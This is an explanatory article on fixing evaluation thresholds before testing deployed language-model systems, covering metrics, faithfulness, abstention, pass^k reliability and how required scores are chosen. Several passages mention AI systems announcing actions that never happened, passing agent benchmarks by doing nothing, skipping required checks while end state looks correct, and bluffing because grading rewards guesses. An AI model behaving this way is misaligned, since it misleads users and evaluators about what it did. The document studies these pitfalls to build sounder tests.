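# Pre-agreed evaluation thresholds for deployed language model systems

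## What is a pre-agreed evaluation threshold, and why fix it before testing?

A pre-agreed evaluation threshold is a minimum test result that an organisation commits to before it tests a new version of a product built on a language model (a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that generates text in reply to text). The organisation writes down in advance how well the version must do, on which cases and by whose judgement. Only a version that reaches the required score, called the acceptance threshold, may go to users. The point in the release process where the organisation decides this is called the release gate.

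Software engineers have long run acceptance tests, and medical researchers have long registered a trial's main outcome before collecting data. The habit is newer for language models. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### The system under test

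Suppose an online household appliance shop puts a help-desk assistant on its website. The assistant answers customers' typed questions by looking up the shop's own documents, and it can issue refunds of up to £100 without approval. It can say something false, such as promising a warranty that doesn't exist, or take a wrong action, such as paying the wrong person.

The model is only one component of the system, though staff will probably call the whole thing "the model". The system also includes the system prompt (a set of standing instructions), a retrieval step that searches the documents and gives the model a few passages, the documents themselves, tools (here, a connection to the payments system), safeguards such as a check that blocks refunds above the limit, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. A change to any of these can change what customers get. For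 example, if an engineer shortens the retrieved passages, the model may receive a rule from the returns policy without the exception at the end, and the assistant may start offering refunds that the policy forbids, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

This happens to the companies that make the models, too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its programming assistant in spring 2026 to three changes outside the model. Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays. They shipped a caching change with a bug that kept discarding the assistant's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. They also added a system-prompt instruction to keep replies short, which hurt the quality of its code. Engineers had tested the prompt change for several weeks and found no regression (a change that makes a system worse at something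 it did before). After the complaints, they ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop.

A threshold has to apply to the whole system that people will use. A good score for the model alone, or for last month's version of the system, doesn't show that the current system meets the threshold.

### Anatomy of a threshold statement

"The assistant must handle refunds accurately" is a wish. Here is a version that somebody could fail:

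Test set R3 holds 400 refund requests that staff drew at random from English-language web chats between July and September. The assistant handles each request three times. A request counts as correct only if all three runs leave the right refund, or the right refusal, in the payments ledger. A program checks the ledger against the decision that two refund specialists recorded beforehand. The required rate is 92%, and the new version replaces the current one only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above that rate.

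A confidence interval is the range of true success rates consistent with the score observed on a sample of 400 cases. The statement has seven parts, and each prevents a disagreement that two honest people could otherwise have.

| Part | In the example | The argument if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Correct ledger entry in all three runs | One person counts a clear, correct reply; the other finds that no refund went out |
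| Population | English-language refund requests by web chat, July to September | One takes the score to cover requests in Spanish; the other doesn't |
| Test set | The 400 requests in R3 | Each uses a different sample and gets a different score |
| Grader | A program, using two specialists' decisions | One trusts a specialist's reading of the chat; the other trusts a language model's |
| Required score | 92% | "Accurate" means 90% to one and 97% to the other |
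| Confidence | Lower end of the interval above 92% | A score of 93% is a pass to one and too close to call for the other |
| Action on failure | Hold the new version | One would release with a warning; the other would wait |

People tend to leave out the confidence row. A score of 93% on 400 cases has a confidence interval of about 90% to 95%, so the true rate could easily be below the bar. Under the statement above, the assistant has to score close to 95% to pass.

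The metric row is easy to get wrong because a system can report success without achieving it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking system, which may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Graders can be just as misleading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the public benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score was 95% after repairs to the test and with a less restrictive setup around the model.

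*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for high-stakes uses of language models, describes setting a threshold as the moment when a commitment to quality becomes "a number somebody has to defend". A real product needs several thresholds and a rule for combining them. *MERCI Cards* requires a system to clear the threshold on every dimension. If the scores were averaged instead, an assistant that paid the wrong people could make up for it by being polite.

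Writing the statement is useful even before anyone runs the test. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how the system should treat edge cases. When the specialists record the right answer for each case, they have to decide, for example, whether the assistant should refund a kettle that arrived a day late but works. Disagreements found at that point are much easier to resolve than those found later.

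### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional software test compares a program's output with the one correct output. For example, 20% tax on £50 must come to £10. The usual aim is for every test to pass. FINOS's *System acceptance testing*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes two differences when testing a language model. The wording of a correct answer varies from run to run, so the test has to check whether the response contains or excludes certain information. A pass rate below 100% will also often be acceptable, so someone has to set the minimum.

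"You have 30 days from delivery" and "The return window closes 30 days after your parcel arrives" are both right, but an exact-match test would reject at least one of them. For some tasks, the problem is not only wording. Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 protocol for planning AI evaluations, that engineers usually build software to a specification they can verify, whereas many tasks people give to AI systems have no single right answer.

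Both the result and the phrasing can vary between runs. If the assistant handles a certain kind of request correctly three times in four, and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a system that operates a computer through its screen solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. These two figures would lead to very different release decisions, so the example statement fixes the number of runs and how to count them.

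An average over many runs doesn't fully solve this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that mean accuracy can't separate a system that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Their measure of consistency takes the success rate *p* on each task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. Consider two assistants that are each right 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of requests and scores 1.0 on consistency; the other fails one run in ten on every request and scores 0.64. The shop could route the predictable failures to human staff. It couldn't do that with the random ones. (Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.)

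Some conventional tests do survive. The check that blocks refunds above £100 is ordinary code, and it should pass every time.

### Before release and in use, absolute and relative

All of this concerns testing before release, on cases with known right answers. Once the assistant is live, the shop can also measure how many customers come back with the same complaint, how long replies take and how often people ask for a human. These measurements reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after customers have met them, and live conversations have no known right answers to check against. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping the two activities separate, with test suites for correctness and regressions, and response times, error rates and user feedback for monitoring. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) says that evaluations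 help to decide when a system is ready to launch, and that measurement should continue afterwards.

A pre-release test predicts live performance only to the extent that it resembles live use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, advises that tests of a customer-facing application should approximate real usage in their prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty.

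Thresholds also differ in what they compare a version with. An absolute threshold is a fixed number, like the 92% above. A relative threshold is set against a baseline, such as the previous version, the existing service or human staff. For example, it might require a new version to score "no more than one percentage point below the current version". Teams can use both types, because each can catch a decline that the other misses. With only an absolute threshold, the shop could replace a version that truly succeeds 98% of the time with one that succeeds 95% of the time, and the new version would still pass. With only a relative threshold, ten releases could each lose one percentage point without breaking the rule, leaving the assistant ten points worse.

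The distinction is less clear in practice, because absolute thresholds are often based on baseline measurements. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), the developers measured one dimension of their system at roughly 92–95% before the study began, then set its threshold at 80% to leave room for ordinary variation. A threshold set this way works well for detecting when something breaks, but it isn't evidence that 80% is good enough for users.

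### Why the bar comes before the score

Suppose the shop runs the refund test without first writing down a threshold, and gets 89%. The product manager, who has promised a launch on Monday, notices that the score is 93% without the gift-card cases, which are rare anyway. An engineer points out that it would be 94% if two correct runs out of three were enough. Somebody else recalls that human staff get about one refund in eight wrong, so 89% is already an improvement. Any of these arguments might be sound, and might have persuaded everyone a week earlier, but nobody would have looked for them if the score had been 96%.

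Asking people to be honest is unlikely to prevent the problem, because no one involved is lying. Carro and colleagues list the same practices among commercial developers, who have an incentive to show their systems in a good light: reporting only the benchmarks that went well, comparing with other systems only when the comparison is favourable, and choosing the most flattering metric.

Researchers make many choices that can change an evaluation's result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show the human bias of anchoring on an irrelevant number, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question content, treatment of outliers and other choices. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have chosen a combination that supported almost any conclusion, and each extra attempt takes seconds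 and costs pennies. Analysis choices can change the main conclusion even when the outputs stay the same. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants and found that the full ranking did not hold up when it revisited its own analysis choices.

Picking the best of several tries inflates a score even if every try is fair, because the highest of several noisy scores is higher on average than a single score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069 purely because of noise, and four other models ranked between them. In their simulation, testing 20 variants privately and keeping the best raised the top score by about 50 points.

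The same arithmetic applies to a release gate. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each on a fresh sample of 400 requests. Chance alone typically moves each score about 1.5 points either way, and the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average. If all 20 prompts are tested on the same 400 requests, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the best score is inflated less. Fixing the threshold in advance isn't enough to prevent this inflation. The team also has to fix which version is tested and how many attempts it gets.

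Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers commit beforehand to many details, including the exact model version and settings, the prompt word for word, the grading model and its instructions, the rule for excluding malformed or refused responses, the main outcome and the decision rule. Researchers also report how many prompts they tried along the way. In a small example of such a commitment, Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered four criteria on a public, time-stamped repository, all computed over the same 1,218 test prompts. Success required meeting all four, so Li could not choose a favourite afterwards.

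### The evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have tried this on a large scale. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to declare their main outcome in advance.

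Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, they might have published close to half of these trials as successes.

Still, this is a small before-and-after comparison. Registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in the sample, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the time. Kaplan and Irvin found that trials used placebos at about the same rate in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparison treatments don't explain the drop. But they could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add. The institute had also taken a larger part in running the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow a causal claim.

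Other comparisons did not find the expected effect. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in preregistered studies, though they had larger samples and more often included a sample size calculation. Vaccaro reads the wider literature as favourable to preregistration, citing work in which preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. The evidence is therefore mixed on how much a written commitment changes what people report. The case for fixing the threshold before testing doesn't depend on that evidence, because the inflation from choosing it after seeing the results follows mathematically.

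A company's release gate also has no public registry like medicine's, where outsiders can compare the plan with the report. Carro and colleagues allow a private registration that only selected stakeholders can see, and they let evaluators depart from the plan if they document and explain the departure. The shop could register its plan by saving the dated threshold statement in the same version-controlled folder as the system prompt before anyone runs R3. The product manager could still argue on Monday for leaving out the gift cards, but everyone in the room would know that this was a change to the plan.

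## What do factual accuracy, faithfulness and task success measure?

The R3 statement needed only one metric, because a refund either reaches the ledger correctly or it doesn't. But most of the assistant's work is answering questions, where "correct" can mean several things. Factual accuracy measures whether what the system says is true. Faithfulness, also called groundedness, measures whether the sources it received support what it says. Task success measures whether the user got what they asked for.

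An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the shop extended its return window from 28 days to 30 last week, and nobody has updated the returns page. A customer asks about a kettle that arrived 29 days ago, and the assistant replies that the window closed yesterday. The reply is faithful to the page but false. Another customer asks whether a British kettle will work in New York. The assistant replies that American sockets supply about 120 volts, so the kettle will heat very slowly. That's true but not faithful, because it came from the model's training and none of the retrieved passages mentions voltage. A third customer gets a correct explanation of the policy, supported by the right passage, but no refund, because the payments tool timed out. The shop would fix these problems in three different places (the page, the prompt and the payments connection),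 and it couldn't work out from a single "quality" score which one needed fixing.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label every sentence of a reply as Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary. Contradicted and Not Mentioned both count as unfaithful, so the voltage sentence fails even though it is true. The strict rule is reasonable because someone who compares the reply with the passages cannot tell a fact the model remembered from one it made up.

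Not all automatic faithfulness metrics are strict. The one used in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counted a reply as faithful unless it contradicted the retrieved passages. A question-answering system scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with various retrieval methods, but 0.978 with no passages, because there was nothing to contradict. A team with a threshold of 0.95 on that metric could have passed by turning off retrieval.

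Models can also do well on one measure and badly on another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from late 2025 on factual questions answered from memory and on longer replies that had to stick to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on memory and fourteenth on documents. The memory ranking could easily mislead someone choosing a model for a document-based help desk.

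### Scoring a reply claim by claim

A reply of several sentences can be partly right, so evaluators often score it in pieces. The approach became well known through FActScore, a 2023 method for checking generated biographies. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, adapted it to test how well 11 models answer questions about British public services. They generated about 22,000 questions, each with a reference answer, from pages on the government's website, gov.uk. The general procedure has four steps:

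1. Split the reply into claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own. "You can return it within 30 days if you haven't used it" makes two.
2. Collect the evidence. For faithfulness, this is whatever the system retrieved. For factual accuracy, it is a source that the organisation trusts, whether or not the system saw it.
3. Label each claim as supported by the evidence or not.
4. Compute precision (supported claims divided by all claims in the reply) and recall (required facts that the reply covers, divided by all required facts).

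The second step determines whether the score measures faithfulness or factual accuracy. Both can use the same claims and arithmetic, and they differ only in the evidence used to check the claims.

For example, a customer asks about returning a leaking kettle. The specialists have listed four facts that a good reply must contain: the customer has 30 days from delivery, faulty goods qualify even after use, the money goes back to the original card, and the shop pays the postage. The assistant's reply makes five claims. It gets the first three facts right, but says that the customer pays the postage and adds that refunds take three days, which is not in the evidence. Three of the five claims are correct, so precision is 60%. The reply includes three of the four required facts, so recall is 75%. Evaluators often combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which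 here is 67%.

A system can score well on precision alone by saying very little. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a document, and is told that it is clean and renewable but has some challenges. They mark such replies as inaccurate because they are useless to the user, even when the document fully supports them. On their questions about images, GPT-5 contradicted the known facts less often than Gemini 3 Pro but left out essential facts more often. These differences partly offset each other, and the two models finished within two points of each other.

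Majithia and colleagues decided against checking claims by web search because the web contains outdated and false accounts of government rules. They also decided against whole gov.uk pages because a grader would have to apply the pages' many conditions ("if you are under 18…") to the person asking. A short reference answer written for that person avoids both problems, but it goes out of date when the policy changes.

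Labels can also be finer than yes or no. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and counts only the supported ones. The precision score is the same as with two labels, but the team can see whether the assistant is making things up or just going off topic.

Splitting a text into claims seems to be the easy step. Two researchers checked 410 machine-split claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). They found that 409 matched the original text and that only three claims were missing.

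Recall is harder to measure well. Majithia and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the number of facts in the reference and cap the result at 1. This doesn't check which required facts a reply covers, so a reply that gives the return window four times in different words could get full recall against four required facts. Their results suggest that something like this may have happened. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average F1 (0.87) when models answered without examples to follow, although its replies made about 17 more claims than the references. If a reference holds ten facts, such a reply makes 27 claims, and an F1 of 0.87 requires about 21 of them to be marked as supported by those ten facts. Either many claims overlapped or the grader (a small Llama model) marked too many claims as supported. Majithia and colleagues report that their own hand checks found little overlap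 and good agreement with human labels, so the figure is hard to explain. A team can avoid the problem by checking separately whether the reply contains each required fact.

### When every claim has to be right

A system can score high on claim-level accuracy and still give many replies that contain an error. If a typical reply makes ten claims, each true with probability 98%, and errors are independent, the chance that it has no errors is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one reply in five contains at least one false claim.

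Errors usually aren't independent, and the share of fully correct replies depends on how they are distributed. With ten claims per reply and 2% of claims false, that share could be as high as 98%, if the false claims are confined to replies in which every claim is false, or as low as 80%, if no reply has more than one. The claim-level score is the same in both cases, so a threshold has to specify whether it means 98% of claims or 98% of replies, which are very different standards.

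In the CitizenQuery results, errors look concentrated in a minority of answers. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median F1 of 0.96, but some answers were bad enough to pull its mean down to 0.81. The Open Data Institute, which led the research, gives examples of serious errors from other models. Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland, and Llama 3.1 8B claimed that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order.

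Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole reply unfaithful. But people who give a single verdict on a whole text don't seem to apply that rule. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five language models to label each sentence in four collections of machine-written summaries that people had already marked as faithful or not. If the human verdicts followed the strict rule, they should track the worst sentence in each summary. On two of the collections, they tracked the average sentence better than the worst one, whichever model supplied the labels. On the other two, they did so with labels from three of the five models.

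A manual check supports this reading. An annotator examined sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had called faithful. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unsupported. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it because it looked suspicious, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. It does show that reviewers can find 95% of replies faithful even when those replies contain many unsupported sentences. A team that wants the strict standard should have reviewers judge each sentence and let a program work out the verdict on the reply.

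### How reliable are the labels?

The findings of two studies seem to conflict on whether people can score faithfulness consistently. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 1, and their scores correlated at 0.96. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated 100 replies from a production system on a five-point scale, and their agreement was 0.01 on a standard measure, which is no better than chance.

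The low agreement in the second study came from uniformly high ratings, not careless annotators. The average rating was 4.78 out of 5, and agreement statistics drop when almost every item gets the same high mark, because there is hardly any variation to agree about. If nearly every reply rates close to 5, a slightly worse version will too, so a gate based on these ratings may not catch it. A count of unsupported claims would give the shop more information.

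Automatic detectors of unfaithful text score very differently depending on where the errors came from. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on HaluEval, a collection of fabrications that researchers had prompted a model to write, and it reached an F1 of 99.6% there. The same method reached only 66–69% on two collections of errors that models had made unprompted. Deliberate fabrications are apparently easy to spot, so an engineer who tests the shop's grader on wrong answers she made up could overestimate how well it works.

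Labeling errors may explain some of the shortfall. RAGTruth, one of the two collections of natural errors, leaves many unsupported passages unmarked, according to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), so a detector that correctly flags them loses points. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites earlier work in which new human labels substantially changed evaluation results. Grader errors also affect published grounding scores. GPT-5, one of two models that Cheng and colleagues used as judges, rejected about 27% of the replies that human raters had accepted. Such scores are safer for comparing systems than for stating how often a system is faithful.

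### Accuracy depends on how often the system answers

The easiest way to raise accuracy is to answer fewer questions. For example, an assistant might receive 1,000 customer questions, 800 easy and 200 hard. If it gets 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones right, its accuracy is 86%. If an engineer then instructs it to pass hard questions to staff, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 95%, even though it is no better at answering either kind.

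This might be an improvement, since 100 customers no longer get wrong answers. But staff now have 200 more questions to handle, and the accuracy figure doesn't show this. A threshold for accuracy on answered questions therefore needs a second threshold for the answer rate (the share of questions that the system tries to answer).

Accuracy on attempted questions can be much higher than accuracy over all questions. On the memory questions from Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and got 49.6% of the rest right, so it answered only 16.0% of all questions correctly. The choice of measure can also change which of two models ranks higher. Over all questions, o3 scored higher than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%), but GPT-5 scored higher on attempted questions (64.3% to 58.2%) because it declined more often.

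Counting every refusal as a wrong answer causes the opposite problem. "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess might earn a point, so guessing always has the higher expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this grading, which most popular benchmarks use, encourages models to bluff. It proposes test instructions that tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

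Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, score models on 6,000 difficult questions and subtract one point for each wrong answer, which is the case *t* = 0.5. Their index is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have come fourth. This is the reason to set a minimum answer rate even when the score penalises errors.

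They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it answered partly right or refused. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it was wrong on about half of all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses the same term for a share of all responses. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama declined more of the questions it couldn't answer.

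Scores on this kind of test have risen a lot. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs AA-Omniscience, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest accuracy on a newer version of the test, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer questions it would get wrong, even if it can answer few correctly.

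These all test memory, as do the widely used SimpleQA questions, which OpenAI released in 2024. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced them with a cleaned-up set of 1,000, also meant to be answered without tools. Such scores are a poor guide to how accurate a system is when it can look things up. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% from memory, but 67.9% on a different set of questions from Cheng and colleagues when it could search the web.

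Declining also needs a definition. Majithia and colleagues class a reply as an abstention if it corrects a mistaken assumption in the question without answering it. That rule would be wrong for the shop, because when a customer asks how to claim on a five-year guarantee that doesn't exist, correcting the mistake is the right answer. Because of its safeguards, Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A shop evaluating its whole system should normally score the reply the customer would get, whichever model wrote it.

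### Checking that the task got done

For an agent (a system that takes actions through tools), the obvious test of task success is to check the state of its environment after it finishes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two conditions for such a test. Succeeding at the task must require the ability the tester wants to measure (task validity), and passing the check must mean that the agent succeeded (outcome validity).

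Well-known benchmarks have violated both conditions. The first version of tau-bench, from 2024, simulated customers who wanted an airline to change or refund bookings. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists published faults in several benchmarks, including that an agent could pass 38% of the airline tasks by doing nothing, because the correct outcome in those tasks was to leave the database unchanged. R3 has the same weakness. If half of its refund requests should be refused, an assistant that cannot connect to the payments system scores 50%, so the shop should report success separately for requests that call for a refund.

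Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, accuracy rose markedly across the models they tested. Some agents had also looked overconfident only because their correct work didn't match a faulty answer key.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the checker didn't detect it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual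 machine with no battery.

The error rate depended on the type of check. WebArena, which matches answers and web addresses among other things, wrongly failed agents in 5 of 23 runs. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in a business database, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. That is encouraging for the shop's ledger check, though 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit doesn't show how often benchmarks pass an agent that failed.

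False passes are the bigger worry for a release gate, and checking only the end state can miss them. The assistant might pay the right refund to the right card after skipping the identity check, or after reading out another customer's address. The final records would be correct in both cases. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had a language model read the full transcripts of the tau-bench runs for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes and missing identity checks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. They exclude all rule violations from their overall reliability score and treat them as hard limits, because an average would hide rare, severe failures.

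Checking only the transcript is no better, since the assistant may announce a refund that never happened. Transcript checks also tend to penalize agents for taking an unexpected route. Anthropic describes an agent that failed a test as written because it found a better solution for the user than the test's designers had. It is sensible to judge task success by the end state and search the transcript only for things that must never happen. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, reading transcripts can also reveal when a bug in the test setup stopped an agent from finishing, which looks like a lack of ability from the pass rate alone.

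On longer tasks, the measured success rate depends on whether partial completion counts. *CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates whole days of office work, each with many checks. Without an AI assistant, 21 professionals met 39.6% of the checks but passed every check on only 6.2% of days. With an assistant, both figures rose by about 20 percentage points, which multiplied the share of checks met by about one and a half and the share of fully successful days by about four.

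Partial credit helps identify what to fix and picks up small improvements that a pass-or-fail score would miss. But it's risky as a release criterion when the steps depend on one another. For example, a refund with the right amount, date, currency and reason code passes four checks out of five even if it goes to the wrong person and the task has therefore failed.

### Succeeding every time

The assistant will handle the same kind of request thousands of times, so one success is weak evidence that it is reliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability 90%, and attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers use pass^k for the probability that *all* k attempts succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds, which in this example is 99.999999%. Pass@k makes sense when somebody can try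 several answers and keep one that works, as a programmer with a good set of tests can, but the shop can't do that with refunds.

Evaluators estimate pass^k and pass@k from *n* recorded runs, *c* of them successful, by considering every possible group of *k* runs. The estimate of pass^k is the share of groups in which every run succeeded, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the pass@k estimate is right on average over repeated evaluations, and the same holds for pass^k.

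An estimate of pass^8 that is right on average can still be far off in a single evaluation. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With ten runs of one task, the estimate is 2.2% for eight successes, 20% for nine and 100% for ten, with no possible values in between. To estimate pass^8 reliably, a team needs many tasks, or many more than ten runs of each.

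The 43% also assumes that every request is equally hard. If the assistant always fails on the same tenth of requests and always succeeds on the rest, its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 90%. A team therefore can't calculate pass^k from the average success rate, and has to repeat each request and examine its results separately.

Current agents show both predictable and random failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of data-analysis tasks. On tasks where the right decision was labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, meaning that it succeeded all three times on every task it ever got right. In the "divert" category, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which all three attempts succeeded, and the best agent succeeded on all three attempts for only 11% of tasks. A single reliability figure for a model would hide differences between categories.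 For example, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on "stop" tasks and steadier on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern.

Repeating a request word for word probably still makes the system look better than it is, because customers phrase the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each instruction, and separately made tools time out or return errors. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many did noticeably worse when requests were reworded. R3 runs each request three times with identical text. The shop could learn more from the same number of runs by rewording the request for the second and third.

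## How is the number chosen?

Agreeing in advance that the shop's assistant must get 92% of refund requests right doesn't make 92% the right threshold. Teams usually justify a threshold by the current system's score, the performance of human staff, what users will tolerate, the consequences of errors, or rules borrowed from safety engineering. These methods can give very different numbers for the same product.

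### Starting from current performance

The easiest method is to measure the current version and set the threshold near its score. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* did this for citation coverage, which normally ran at 88–95%, by setting the threshold below that range. Its threshold for task success was well below the system's usual score. For safety tests, it required a 95% pass rate, which it described as near-zero tolerance, and left the other 5% as room for borderline queries. That is reasonable if the failures really are borderline, but a version that failed the worst 5% of cases would get the same score. A threshold based on the current system also carries over the system's existing faults.

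Human performance is a more meaningful comparison if staff would otherwise do the work, but few organisations have measured it. The shop's figure of one wrong refund in eight comes from somebody's memory, and staff may have handled harder requests than the assistant will get. For a fair comparison, the shop could give the 400 requests in R3 to ordinary staff and score their decisions with the same program.

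An organisation that bases the number on staff performance would also have to decide which staff to compare with. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard the average dermatologist would not meet.

Matching humans isn't always necessary, either. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* that even a modestly accurate system can be useful if it reduces workload or gives more people access to care.

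### Do people accept fewer errors from AI?

A team could also ask people how many errors they would accept. In spring 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. One question described a nurse who correctly refers 84 of every 100 chest-pain emergencies. Physicians wanted an AI system to refer 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need a referral, and both groups wanted the system to cut that to 50.

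These demands conflict, because a system that refers more people catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. Arvidsson told the University of Gothenburg, in *AI must outperform physicians*, that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, because it only has to label everyone sick. A survey about only one type of error will therefore tend to produce a number that a useless system can easily meet.

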